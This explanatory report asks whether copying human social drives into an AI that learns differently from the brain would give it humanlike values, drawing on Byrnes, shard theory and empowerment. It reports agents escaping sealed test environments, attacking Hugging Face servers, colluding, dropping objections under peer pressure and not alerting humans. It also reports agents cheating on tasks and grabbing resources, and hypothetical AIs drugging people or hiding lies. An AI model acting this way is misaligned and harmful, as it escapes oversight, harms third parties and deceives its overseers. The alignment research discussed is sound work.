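# Would humanlike drives produce humanlike values in an AI that does not learn as the brain does?

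## What is being asked, and how learners acquire values

Human values are partly learned. A newborn has inborn signals such as pain, hunger and pleasure in company. Over years, these signals train the brain to care about things that genes could not have specified in advance, such as a particular friend, a football club or paying one's debts. Engineers also train artificial networks by reward. Would copying the inborn signals into such a network give it similar values, or does the outcome depend on how the brain learns? The question matters in practice because one proposal for making advanced AI safe is to copy the signals that lead people to be kind.

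In this report, a *drive*, or innate reward, is an unlearned signal that trains the learner by scoring events as good or bad for it. A *value* is something a learner has come to pursue or avoid for its own sake, including in situations it never met in training. The *learner* is the part of a system that changes with experience, together with its architecture (how its parts connect) and its learning rule.

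Suppose a three-year-old has a drive that rewards her for seeing a friend pleased. She hands her friend a toy, the friend beams, and her brain registers the event as good. After twenty years and thousands of such events, she is glad to hear that the same friend is happy in another country, even though she will never see the smile. Now suppose an engineer builds the same signal into an artificial network that controls a robot in the same household, so that the network receives reward whenever a friend's face lights up. After twenty years, the network may care about the friend's happiness, but it may equally care about smiling faces or the reward itself, because all three fit the same history of rewards.

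### Drives, learner and experience

Values depend on a learner's drives, how it learns and what it experiences. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, writes about *brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical general AI that would use the same learning principles as the human brain, with whatever drives its builders chose. His *Two paths forward* gives a deliberately simple recipe for good values in such a system, which combines suitable inborn social instincts with suitable life experience. An affectionate upbringing is not enough on its own. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in human families, with love and firm limits, and the stories often end with the animal mauling someone. The wolf example is weaker evidence for the role of drives than it seems, because wolves differ from children in their brains as well as their drives. As evidence that experience also matters,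 Byrnes cites feral children and the children of a Romanian orphanage, who presumably had ordinary human drives.

The recipe has no term for the learner because Byrnes assumes a brain-like one. *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) also takes the learner as given when it compares people with squirrels. Their cortexes run roughly similar learning algorithms, but the human brainstem rewards social status and the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts. Similarly, one artificial learning algorithm can master chess or Go, depending on the reward and the data. These examples vary the drive and keep the learner roughly the same. In this report's question, the drive and the experience are the same and only the learner differs.

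It is hard to keep experience fixed, because a learner's actions affect what happens to it next. A child who learns early that jokes please her friend will later hear more laughter than one who learns that sharing does. The comparison therefore keeps only the surroundings the same, meaning the family, the language, the culture and the friend. If the child and the network then have different experiences in those surroundings, that difference counts as an effect of the learner.

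### How reward shapes behavior

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. At each step, the system observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes the reward, which measures immediate performance, from the "value function", which measures long-run performance. The term "value function" could mislead here, because it refers to a forecast of reward and not to something anyone cares about for its own sake, so *value estimate* is a safer name.

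The forecast has an exact form. Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the return from time t as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The value estimate of a situation is the return the learner can expect from there if it follows its current policy. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away counts as 0.86 now, and one 17 steps away as 0.84. With γ at 0 the learner pursues only what it can get immediately.

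Murphy points out that, at ten steps a second, a γ of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. A smile one minute away is then 600 steps off and counts for less than a trillionth as much as a smile now. With that setting, the robot's network would learn to hand over a present at once, and would gain practically nothing from hiding it until a birthday. The robot has exactly the same drive as the child, but this value of γ changes what it can learn from that drive.

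Some learners also have a *world model*, an acquired knowledge of what exists and what leads to what. It lets the child picture her friend unwrapping the present before she has bought it. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), such a model can help an artificial agent by generating imagined experience to train on, searching ahead through possible actions, and helping work out which actions led to a distant reward. "Model-free" learners have no world model and rely on trial and error in the real environment.

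*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out what led to a reward. Suppose that at dinner the child passes the bread, tells a joke and knocks over a glass, and a moment later her friend laughs. She will do more of whichever action gets the credit, even if that is knocking over glasses. The problem gets harder as rewards become rarer and more delayed. It also arises inside the learner, where some process must determine which of a vast number of connections to strengthen. Brains and artificial networks may well do this differently, which is one reason to suspect that they could learn different things from the same drive.

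Many artificial systems divide the work between two modules. In the *actor-critic* design, as *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes it, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how good they are. The actor improves its policy using the critic's feedback, a *reward prediction error*, which is the difference between the reward the system receives or now expects and the reward it expected before. Once the child's friend reliably smiles at a certain toy, the smile produces no error and the child learns nothing more from it, though the child can still learn a good deal from an unexpected laugh.

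### Three learners

Byrnes thinks the human brain is an actor-critic learner with a world model, of a kind nobody has built yet. The neuroscientist Amitai Shenhav describes motivation differently. In a talk summarized in Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026), he argued that the brain probably has a single objective and may not represent goals explicitly at all. If so, a list of separate drives to copy into an AI would be a poor description of what a child has.

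Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem* produces useless output at first and improves only through learning within a lifetime. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes (2026) includes in it the cortex (with the hippocampus), the striatum and the cerebellum, counting part of the amygdala as cortex and part as striatum. These regions make up over 90% of the brain by volume, with about 80% in the cortex and striatum together and about 10% in the cerebellum. The *steering subsystem* makes up under 10% and is chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Its wiring is largely fixed by genes, and it runs reflexes and supplies the drives that train the learning subsystem.

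"From scratch" means that the cortex has no content at birth. On this hypothesis, it still has inborn learning rules, an inborn large-scale wiring plan and inborn settings such as how fast each region learns. The steering subsystem has its own senses. For example, a mouse brainstem contains a circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to a circuit for running away, with no help from the visual cortex. But Byrnes stresses that the steering subsystem has no direct access to learned concepts such as debt or popularity. In the running example, an inborn circuit cannot directly access the thought "my friend is pleased".

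An artificial *from-scratch learner* is an agent that starts with random connections and receives reward from the beginning. Engineers usually train it by *backpropagation*, which computes how much each connection contributed to an error. One example is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that also learns a world model. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, observes that if its reward were always zero, it would produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice. Such a learner needs some drive before it can have any values. If it were rewarded for friends' smiles, that reward would already be influencing it while it learned everything it knows about friends.

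Developers train a *pretrained language model* in a different order, first to predict human text and only afterwards by reward or by examples of desired behavior. By the time the network is rewarded for pleasing a friend, it has already absorbed many descriptions of friendship, presents and hurt feelings, and it may act kindly before the drive has had any effect. Byrnes argues that such models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation and differ so profoundly from agents trained by reward that findings about one do not carry over to the other. Adam Marblestone, in the magazine *Asterisk*, adds that a brain keeps learning throughout life, while a language model's store of knowledge stays fixed once training ends.

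### How secure is the division of the brain?

The two-part picture is Byrnes's own synthesis, though others have proposed similar ones. It resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, in which newer layers sit on top of a reptilian core. Byrnes rejects that theory's account of evolution, because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all the supposed layers. Marblestone, who is sympathetic, calls the synthesis "far from validated in its details", but he finds support for it in a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is what one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions in those regions, though it does not show that the cortex starts out empty.

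Researchers disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch, although Byrnes finds it hard to tell how many hold each view because few neuroscientists have put the question in these terms. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly believes it does. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution built specialized modules into the mind, would probably disagree, as would researchers who regard evolution as a kind of pretraining that leaves the cortex useful from the start.

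Evidence from newborns does not settle whether the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that cortical control of eye, face, head and limb movements is absent at birth and emerges slowly over the first year and beyond. But neurons in the visual cortex of animals that have never seen anything already respond selectively to lines at particular angles. A defender of learning from scratch can reply that spontaneous waves of activity in the retina train the cortex before the eyes open, and blocking those waves does disrupt cortical development. A brain also grows, wires itself and learns at the same time, so there may be no clear moment at which it counts as untrained.

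The dispute matters because its answer determines what an engineer would have to copy. If Byrnes is right, a child's inborn concern for others lies in a small steering subsystem, which someone could in principle reproduce and attach to a different learner. If the cortex also has inborn content about faces, persons or fairness, copying the drive alone would miss part of what produced the child's values.

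### Four possible outcomes

After the transplant, the network might grow up with the *same values* as the child, meaning values within the range found among people raised in similar surroundings. It might have *the same kinds of value with different objects*. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes an AI that cares about the welfare of teddy bears and uses resources on them that could have gone to people. The network might also have *quite different values*. Byrnes imagines an AI so intent on pleasure that it straps everyone to tables on heroin drips. Or it might have *no stable values*, only habits that last as long as the training conditions do.

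Byrnes expects the heroin outcome when the drive he calls Sympathy Reward (roughly, pleasure at a friend's pleasure) acts alone, and thinks that in people a second drive, Approval Reward, restrains it. A network with only one drive might therefore diverge from the child because it lacks the others, not because it learns differently, so a fair comparison has to give the network all of the child's drives.

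During training the four outcomes can look identical, because a network with any of them may hand over the toy. Observers can tell them apart only in situations where the friend's happiness, the visible smile and the reward do not all occur together.

| Outcome | In a new situation | After the reward stops |
|---|---|---|
| Same values | Leaves a present for the friend to open after the two have parted | Goes on helping the friend |
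| Same kinds of value, different objects | Comforts a doll while the friend waits | Goes on looking after the doll |
| Quite different values | Drugs the friend, or puts up pictures of smiling faces | Goes on producing smiles, or tries to get the reward back |
| No stable values | Acts erratically, or repeats whatever worked in the nearest training case | Drifts, or takes up whatever the next reward favors |

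Both tests can give ambiguous results. If a network ignores an unhappy friend in an unfamiliar setting, it may not care, or it may not have noticed that the friend is unhappy. To tell which, an experimenter has to check whether the network can recognize the friend's unhappiness when asked, or when recognizing it serves some other purpose.

The results of stopping the reward are even harder to interpret. If the experimenter also stops all learning, most networks will behave exactly as before, whatever they value, because reward usually changes the policy only through learning. If learning continues, helping may fade even in a network that had come to help for the friend's sake, because its value estimates keep adjusting to the missing reward. The test is informative when the network can detect that the reward has stopped and predict that helping will bring none, but has not yet had time to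 retrain. If it still helps, it was not helping to get the reward.

Human evidence on this point is indirect because nobody can switch off a child's drives. But rewards from other people can stop. Byrnes notes that parents often succeed in shaping a child's behavior while the child lives with them, but that years later, in a distant city, the grown child often settles into quite different habits and beliefs. If someone stops being kind once their parents are no longer there to praise them, the kindness was probably a means to the praise. Continued kindness is better evidence of a value, though the person still has an inborn pleasure in a friend's smile, which could be sustaining it.

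## The case that humanlike drives need a brain-like learner

Byrnes argues that people grow up kind because they have inborn pleasures, such as enjoying a friend's smile. He expects an AI that learned as the brain does, but without such pleasures, to be ruthless. His description of these drives also gives a strong reason to think they would fail in a different kind of learner. The drives reward thoughts, so they can work only in a learner that has the right thoughts. Byrnes does not make this argument directly, because his work assumes a brain-like learner.

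### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

The brain-like AGI that Byrnes (2025) describes in *Foom & Doom 2* uses the same algorithmic tricks that let people invent science and carry out long projects. It need not imitate the spiking of neurons or copy anyone's brain.

A brain-like AGI, like any reinforcement learner, would have a *reward function* in its source code, the rule that decides what earns reward. Evolution set the reward function in humans, and Byrnes, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, credits it with people's compassion, helpfulness and respect for norms. He considers the choice of reward function by far the most important place to intervene to make a brain-like AGI safe.

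Byrnes thinks an AI without a humanlike reward function would not pick up kindness simply from the people around it. *Foom & Doom 2* gives the example of a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. By watching him, you learn that people who stand there get ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds, but this gives you no reason to join the queue unless you already like ice cream. Most people also react to Ahmed himself, feeling sorry for him if he looks sad or avoiding the queue because they look down on him. Byrnes attributes these reactions to inborn social drives. A learner without such drives could understand Ahmed's feelings and still treat them only as useful information, much as a hunter uses knowledge of what an animal wants.

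Byrnes calls it a misconception that habit could replace a drive. On that view, a learner that benefits from cooperating in 95% of situations might become cooperative in general. He compares this to psychologists' attempts to teach psychopaths to care about other people, which he says only make them better at faking empathy. His objection is convincing for a learner that can recognize the other 5% of situations. A learner that can't might cooperate in those too, but it would do so less as its abilities grew.

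In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) applies the argument to artificial superintelligence. An AI that could run a company for years would need a way to find actions that work, since random ones almost never do. Byrnes sees only two ways that succeed in practice, which are imitating people and searching for actions that bring about desired outcomes. He calls the second "consequentialism". He thinks that brains use this search, and that it will use any means the objective doesn't rule out. In his examples, "it's good if the human is happy" becomes a reason to drug the human, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

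Existing programs have done similar things on a small scale. One paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. But in Byrnes's view, people are planners too, and most are not ruthless. He attributes the difference to their social drives, so to make his argument he needs to say what those drives are.

### Sympathy and approval

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes proposes two main social drives, each with a counterpart directed at enemies. He offers them as a simplified picture of a circuit that he has not yet confirmed in the brain.

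| Drive | The thought it rewards | The desire it develops into |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy Reward | A friend is feeling good | That friends and people one admires should be happy and not suffer |
| Approval Reward | A friend is feeling good while thinking about me | That they should like me, admire me and give me credit for helping; later, pride in being a certain kind of person |
| Schadenfreude Reward | An enemy is feeling bad | To see enemies suffer |
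| Provocation Reward | An enemy is feeling bad while thinking about me | To pick fights |

Byrnes would leave the two hostile drives out of an AI. When the three-year-old hands over her toy, she gets Sympathy Reward from her friend's delight and Approval Reward because her friend is delighted with her. Both rewards can also be negative, so it hurts her to think that her friend is miserable or is angry with her.

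The two friendly drives produce different sorts of desire. Sympathy Reward makes a person want the world to contain more pleasure and less pain, which a sufficiently powerful planner could pursue by appalling means. Approval Reward starts with praise from people who are present. A child then learns to imagine how her friend would feel about her when the friend is away, and the imagined approval is pleasant too. In time she takes pride in being generous even when nobody is watching. Byrnes points out that people even care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. This kind of desire gives a person no reason to seize power, because an imagined observer can't be brainwashed into approving.

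Both drives depend on the learner because they respond to what the child is *thinking*. She must have a concept of other people's feelings, and it must come to mind when she deals with people. An inborn circuit must also have some connection that lets it detect that concept. The household robot's reward for a friend's smile requires only a camera and a smile detector. That signal is therefore a poor copy of Sympathy Reward, even if it happens to arrive on the same occasions. It cannot reward the robot for imagining that a distant friend is happy, or withhold reward when the friend is smiling through tears.

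This is the best reason to doubt that anyone could transfer a human drive unchanged from a brain to another learner. But it directly supports requiring only certain abilities, not the brain's way of acquiring them. A transformer might meet the requirements without learning as the brain does, if it could represent a friend's feelings and its designers had found a way to read that representation.

### Byrnes's doubts about copying the drives

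Human social drives have always come with a human body, culture and speed of thought. Byrnes warns that the same drives in an AI therefore need not lead to the same behavior. Raising the robot in the child's household deals with culture but leaves the differences in body and speed. If a friend takes two seconds to smile, a network that thinks a hundred times faster than a child can do more than three minutes' worth of the child's thinking in that time. It may have moved on to other things before the reward arrives.

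An AI with both friendly drives might also care about the wrong beings. People seem to have inborn detectors for other people, which respond to faces, gaits, speech sounds and soft touch. These detectors reliably lead people to care about their families but not about bacteria, while individuals and cultures differ over flies. Byrnes thinks engineers could build comparable detectors with ordinary machine learning. But people also decide, without quite noticing, whom to feel for. Sympathy with someone in pain is unpleasant, which gives a person a motive to ignore the sufferer. A network that had the same detectors but directed its attention differently might ignore different people.

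Byrnes spent a long time on the worry that great differences in power could undermine honesty. Among people of similar strength, anyone who cheats risks exposure and shame. A superintelligence might devise plans without that risk, or might alter people's brains so that they adored it. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents this as a debate between an optimist and a pessimist, using Byrnes's own honesty as the test case. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught, which looks like simple fear. But he worries about getting caught even when the other person would hardly mind the lie, and he willingly annoys people by disagreeing with them openly. He concludes that he is protecting his image of himself as an honest person, and that this kind of pride can survive great differences in power, though only under the right conditions. He acknowledges that his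 experience may not be typical. One person's introspection is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave, but it does show that the drives for approval and honesty can favor different choices in someone who has both.

Whether an AI that takes pride in honesty ends up being honest or only seeming so may depend on how the pride first forms. A man might become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs. Or he might love wine first, then come to admire other people who love it, and end up proud to be one of them. Byrnes suspects that an AI that started from other people's approval would learn to *seem* honest, because seeming honest predicts people's immediate reactions better than being honest does. He would rather start with an inborn dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, which he thinks grew into his own scruples about honesty, though he is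 unsure how. If he is right, copying the obviously social drives would not be enough to reproduce even a social virtue like honesty.

The strength of each drive also matters. An AI with overwhelming Sympathy Reward would pursue bliss whatever the consequences, and one with almost none would be unaffected by it, so Byrnes expects a useful range in between. He concedes that this argument is not airtight and that he does not know where the range lies. The human settings are an uncertain guide because evolution arrived at them in a human brain. A network that learned more readily from sympathy than from approval would presumably need different settings to produce the same balance between the two.

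Byrnes, then, would start from the human drives but leave some out, including bloodlust, status-seeking and whatever causes teenage angst. He admits that someone who understood algorithms but had never met a human would find the scheme absurdly convoluted, and says it would be surprising if imitating biology turned out to be the best plan. The advantage of imitating it is that people have long experience of how human motives go wrong.

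### Where Marblestone and Zador differ from Byrnes

Marblestone agrees that drives deserve far more attention, but he thinks more highly of existing learners. His essay in *Asterisk* divides modern AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and he thinks the field has "substantially mastered" architectures and learning rules but barely explored the signals. Byrnes disagrees about existing learners. As recently as 4 December 2026, in *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), he attributed human intelligence to a fairly uniform learning algorithm centered on the cortex, which he considers different from language models and more powerful.

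If Marblestone is right, engineers mainly lack the reward function for the transplant. Byrnes thinks they also lack the right kind of learner. If so, a transplant that failed today would not show whether the reward function or the learner was at fault. The two still partly agree, because Marblestone accepts that there is a gap in lifelong learning and that a brain-like AGI would need extra circuits to connect its inborn signals with its learned concepts.

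Some of the biology in *Asterisk* supports the view that drive and learner are hard to separate. A young songbird memorizes an older bird's song and then practices its own thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorized version or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits stop correcting it. To compute this reward, the bird needs a memory of the older bird's song, a way to compare sounds and a way to tell when it is singing to a mate. An engineer could not copy the reward as a fixed list of events and scores. Other drives look more self-contained. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the animals meet again. A simple version of loneliness might therefore be easier to copy into an AI than the songbird's reward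 for matching a song.

Marblestone would like researchers to compare the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. He also takes up a suggestion by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has said that maternal instinct gives him hope because it lets a baby control a far more capable mother. The example is relevant to Byrnes's worry about power because few power imbalances are as great as the one between a mother and a newborn. Marblestone calls Hinton's idea "wacky-sounding" but thinks it could become a research program. He cautions that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to an artificial superintelligence.

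In *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026), Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, starts from existing language models. He describes their final round of training, which rewards helpful and harmless behavior, as a "veneer" that people can easily strip away. He proposes that AI safety should borrow an arrangement from brains, in which a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system.

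Zador's main example is from July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI were working on a cybersecurity test in environments that were supposed to be sealed. They broke out and began communicating, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack lasting several days on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then dropped the objection when another agent urged it to continue. A few agents withdrew, but almost none tried to alert a human. Zador concludes that the agents knew they were doing wrong and did not care. He uses "know" to mean that a system represents the harm internally, and "care" to mean that the harm changes what it does.

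His sense of caring is weaker than having a value, because an agent that avoided harm only to escape detection would also count as caring. The incident also doesn't show that missing drives were to blame, since people have a full set of social drives and still sometimes voice an objection and then go along with the group. Zador adds to Byrnes's case an emphasis on lasting control. A drive that shapes a learner only at the end of training may produce the right words but stop controlling what the learner does when the situation changes. If this diagnosis is right, the fault is in how the wants are connected to the rest of the system, and engineers might be able to fix it without discovering the cortex's algorithm.

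### What language models achieved in 2026

Byrnes's case that a brain-like learner is still to come rests on a limit he sees in language models. In the discussion under Byrnes (2026), *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, he says that people can do a kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, that language models never will. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Over such a span, people on their own invented writing, science and industry. Byrnes thinks current kinds of language models could not do anything similar, because they would have no reliable way to decide which of their new ideas to keep, and their errors would pile up.

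When Byrnes wrote about this limit in July 2026, language models had already found answers to the unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, and to the Jacobian conjecture, about when one polynomial map can undo another. Byrnes replied that mathematicians could absorb such results quickly, using concepts they already had or could learn from textbooks. He contrasted them with the two centuries in which mathematicians went, as he put it, from having no number theory to the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures linking distant parts of mathematics. He does think reinforcement learning can make advances that large. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, surpassed centuries of human knowledge of those games within days. One commenter objected that Go has unusual properties that make it a poor guide to most other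 fields.

The mathematical results show that language models can do more than repeat what people have already written, but they do not refute Byrnes's claim, which is about building whole bodies of new concepts without human help. That claim remains unrefuted partly because it is hard to test. Nobody can run the sealed-box experiment, and Byrnes says he finds it tricky to turn the supposed limit into predictions about what future models will do. He is confident that they will not invent technology centuries beyond ours and colonize the galaxy, but he only leans toward thinking that they could not wipe out humanity. An AI could therefore transform most human work without contradicting him.

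The behavior of agents in 2026 challenges the premise more directly. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an update to the book of the same name, describes successive populations of agents that formed over the summer, were wiped out and started again. The agents coordinated to cheat on tasks, acquired resources and internet access, chose leaders and looked into their own mortality. They pursued long projects that nobody had assigned them, which is part of what Byrnes associates with brains. They did not build up a new science, but they had weeks rather than centuries to try.

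If the premise is false and language models can do everything brains can, Byrnes's explanation of human kindness would be unaffected, because it concerns the hypothalamus and brainstem, not transformers. His warning about ruthlessness would still apply, but in a weaker form. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that either language models never reach superintelligence and a different kind of AI does, or developers get them there by making them rely on consequentialist search, which would make them dangerous. A commenter replied that a language model trained further by reward might become a planner with humanlike goals, because it began by imitating humans. Byrnes expects the influence of that imitation to fade as the model learns more for itself. He has no measurement of how fast it fades, and the behavior of the Hugging Face agents does not provide one, since some of them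 voiced human scruples and most of them joined the attack anyway.

The practical case for Byrnes's recipe would be weakened most. Marblestone says that if sufficiently large language models are enough, Byrnes's model of the brain is of little use for AI safety. It would also be harder to argue that humanlike drives need a brain-like learner, because a language model that could reason as well as a person would presumably have a concept of a friend's pleasure and be able to think about it while the friend was away.

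Its training might still be the wrong kind. According to the conference paper *RL in Name Only*, reinforcement learning for language models usually defines the model's situation as only the text so far. The paper argues that this and a related assumption simplify the problem so much that it does not really need reinforcement learning. A Sympathy Reward added to such a setup would ordinarily score what the model had written about a friend, whereas in the child it scores her thought of the friend as she is having it.

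## The case that simple rewards and general learning are enough

Quintin Pope, a computer scientist, thinks today's artificial networks already learn in much the same way as brains. He and the AI safety researcher Alex Turner developed *shard theory*, which they and their colleagues set out in a series of online posts, *Shard Theory* (2022). According to the theory, a child comes to care about her friend through a process that could happen in almost any network that learns from reward. If the theory is right, an engineer who copies a child's drives may not need to copy her cortex as well.

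### From a lollipop to a value

Shard theory shares Byrnes's picture, in which the cortex learns from scratch and inborn circuits reward it. Much of that learning consists of predicting what the senses will deliver next. Pope and Turner give the example, retold in *Shard theory: is it true for humans?*, of a baby who likes juice. The baby learns to grab the pouch, then to go and find it, and eventually to work out where it might be. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), explains the steps in more detail, using a lollipop.

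A newborn moves at random until a lollipop lands on his tongue. The sugar sets off an inborn reward circuit, which strengthens whatever computations are running now and were not running a moment ago. One of these might make him reach for a bright red disk in the middle of his vision. That computation will be more likely to run the next time he sees a red disk, and if reaching brings another lollipop, it will become stronger. Perhaps he also cried, and an adult brought the lollipop within reach. The reward then strengthens the crying too, and the two computations join into a longer routine. The reward also strengthens any random twitches that came at the right moment, but these rarely help to bring the next lollipop, so they seldom develop beyond a tic.

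A *shard* is a learned influence on choice that becomes active only in certain contexts, as the reaching does when a red disk appears. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner then worked, gives an example much like the three-year-old's. When a person sees a friend smile, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a friendship shard, which favors plans that involve the friend.

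An early shard is hardly more than a habit. It becomes more like a value as the child acquires a world model, because a thought can then activate it. For example, she can think of her friend while shopping and buy a present for next week. In a June 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope said that a shard can even respond to the way someone is thinking, as when a person notices a rude thought and steers away from it. He compares reward to a chisel because it shapes a learner's values without being what the learner values.

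Because shards depend on context, they can conflict. Pope's interviewer, Daniel Filan, brought up people on a diet who don't want Oreos near them. Pope replied that hiding the Oreos would be pointless if people weighed a fixed liking for Oreos against a fixed liking for fitness, but makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates a desire that is otherwise dormant. Udell explains in the same way why someone might turn down a top law school for fear of becoming more selfish there, and why most people avoid heroin although they know how strongly it would reward them. These explanations are plausible, but psychologists knew about such conflicts long before shard theory, and other theories of self-control can also account for them.

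Udell also predicts that a learner should pick up many stand-ins for the rewarded event at once, since it will come to value, at least slightly, anything it can represent that helps bring a little more reward. A robot rewarded for a friend's smile would then come to care somewhat about the friend's happiness, about smiling faces and about telling jokes, which is a mixture of the outcomes described earlier. Udell finds this hopeful, because even a few humanlike shards among many strange ones would have some influence on what a powerful AI did.

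### How alike are brains and networks?

The lollipop story requires only a network that starts with little content, a signal that strengthens recent computations, and some way of learning about the world, so it could apply to systems other than brains. Pope thinks that brains and language models both get most of their abilities from prediction, with a small amount of reinforcement learning to direct them. Engineers arrived at this combination by looking for whatever worked, without trying to copy the brain, and Pope takes that as a sign that few ways of learning work well. In a 2023 reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that possible minds vary enormously, Pope argued that the minds people could build soon occupy a small part of that range, because they would have similar learning methods and similar data, most of it written by humans.

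In the same reply, Pope compares training code to the genome, and a network's connection strengths to the connections between neurons. Evolution could change only the genome, so it could influence people's values only indirectly. People like ice cream because eating it activates their inborn reward circuits during their own lives. Pope concludes that engineers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He grants that this is harder than it sounds, because the reward function is often a trained network whose exact behavior its makers do not know.

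On AXRP he gave more direct evidence that brains and networks are alike. Researchers have recorded brain activity in people processing text and given the same text to a language model. A linear transformation, which only rescales and adds up the model's internal activations, predicts the recordings much better when the model is trained than when its connections are random. In some studies the predictions are about as accurate as the noise in the recordings allows. They also improve when researchers train the model to predict several words ahead, which is probably closer to what the brain does. These results suggest that brains and networks represent language in similar ways, but they are little evidence about motives, since two people can understand a sentence equally well and want different things.

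Pope also argues that brains and networks tend to settle on similar solutions when several would fit the data. Training a network involves randomness, which spoils any solution that needs every connection to have exactly the right strength, so training favors solutions that survive small changes. Brains are noisy too, so Pope expects the same of them. Filan asked how anyone knows that the variation in brains is noise and not a signal nobody understands. Pope said he had always heard that brains are noisy but did not know the observations behind that claim.

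The data matter as well, and Pope thinks they largely determine how a network generalizes. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to tell whether points lay inside a circle. When they then corrected it on a single point near the edge, the network tended to change the radius of the whole circle instead of making an exception for that point. Filan objected that brains and networks should then turn out quite different, because they learn from different data. Pope answered that different data can lead to surprisingly similar results. Language models can learn to classify images, and blind people have much the same morals as people who can see. People who have had only one hemisphere of the brain since soon after birth also behave much like everyone else.

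The human cases are good evidence that values can survive large changes in what a person senses and in how much brain the person has. But all these people have human drives and a cortex with human learning rules, so the cases can't show what would happen if backpropagation replaced those rules.

Pope thinks the learner matters too. He wants AI to form its values by a process as close as possible to the human one, and compares this to having a painter copy a painting instead of photographing it. A photograph captures the colors better, but a painter may also reproduce the brushwork and the smell of the paint, even if nobody thought to ask for them. He also lists features of the brain, apart from its rewards, that probably affect people's values, including infants' tendency to look at faces, the distances between brain regions and the amount of noise in neurons. His disagreement with Byrnes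 is therefore mostly about how close existing networks already are to the human process.

### Curiosity and keeping options open

Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI, thinks engineers would not need to copy most human drives at all. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) argues that a capable learner will develop much the same motives by itself, because almost any long-term aim is easier to achieve with more *empowerment*. Roughly, this means having many options. Researchers led by Klyubin gave it a mathematical definition in 2005, which in the version Cannell prefers is

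E = max I(A; S)

where A is the agent's next sequence of actions, S is the state of the world afterwards, and I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, or how much S reveals about A. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions. In a world without chance, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about. A child who can bring about four states from inside a playpen has an empowerment of 2 bits. If opening the gate gives her 64, she has 6 bits. The original definition used what the agent senses later instead of the state of the world, but an agent could then score well by moving about in front of a mirror.

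Simulated agents that pursue only approximations of empowerment move to the centers of rooms, use keys, escape predators and learn to walk. Cannell derives many human motives from the same principle. Money and knowledge give people more options, and curiosity helps them find out what their options are. Much of what a person can achieve depends on other people, so a learner that seeks influence over its surroundings will also seek status. The main exceptions are sexual attraction, love, empathy and altruism, for which Cannell thinks evolution had to provide something extra.

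In an exchange of online comments with Byrnes, Cannell said that by "values" he meant long-term goals such as saving the world, getting rich or doing God's work. In his view, people learn these goals from their culture, and an AI that learned from human experience would absorb them too. Its values would mostly fall within the human range. Cannell thinks truly alien values would require an alien cultural history.

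Byrnes disagrees about where the motives come from. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2022), he argues that a baby can't work out which actions will leave it with more options, so evolution supplied separate drives, such as fear of heights, that usually have that effect. Even adults often gain power without understanding how. A man with a quick temper may benefit because people learn not to cross him, but he doesn't get angry in order to gain that benefit.

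Cannell replied, in comments that Byrnes included in the post, that babies do not need to understand empowerment to learn from it. A baby learns to control its own limbs, and the same learning signal leads it to control whatever else affects its life, including its parents' beliefs. He thinks the desire for status begins this way. Byrnes thinks the desire is partly inborn, because people differ in how much they care about status and their genes seem to explain some of the difference. He would expect people to differ less if status were only a means to other ends.

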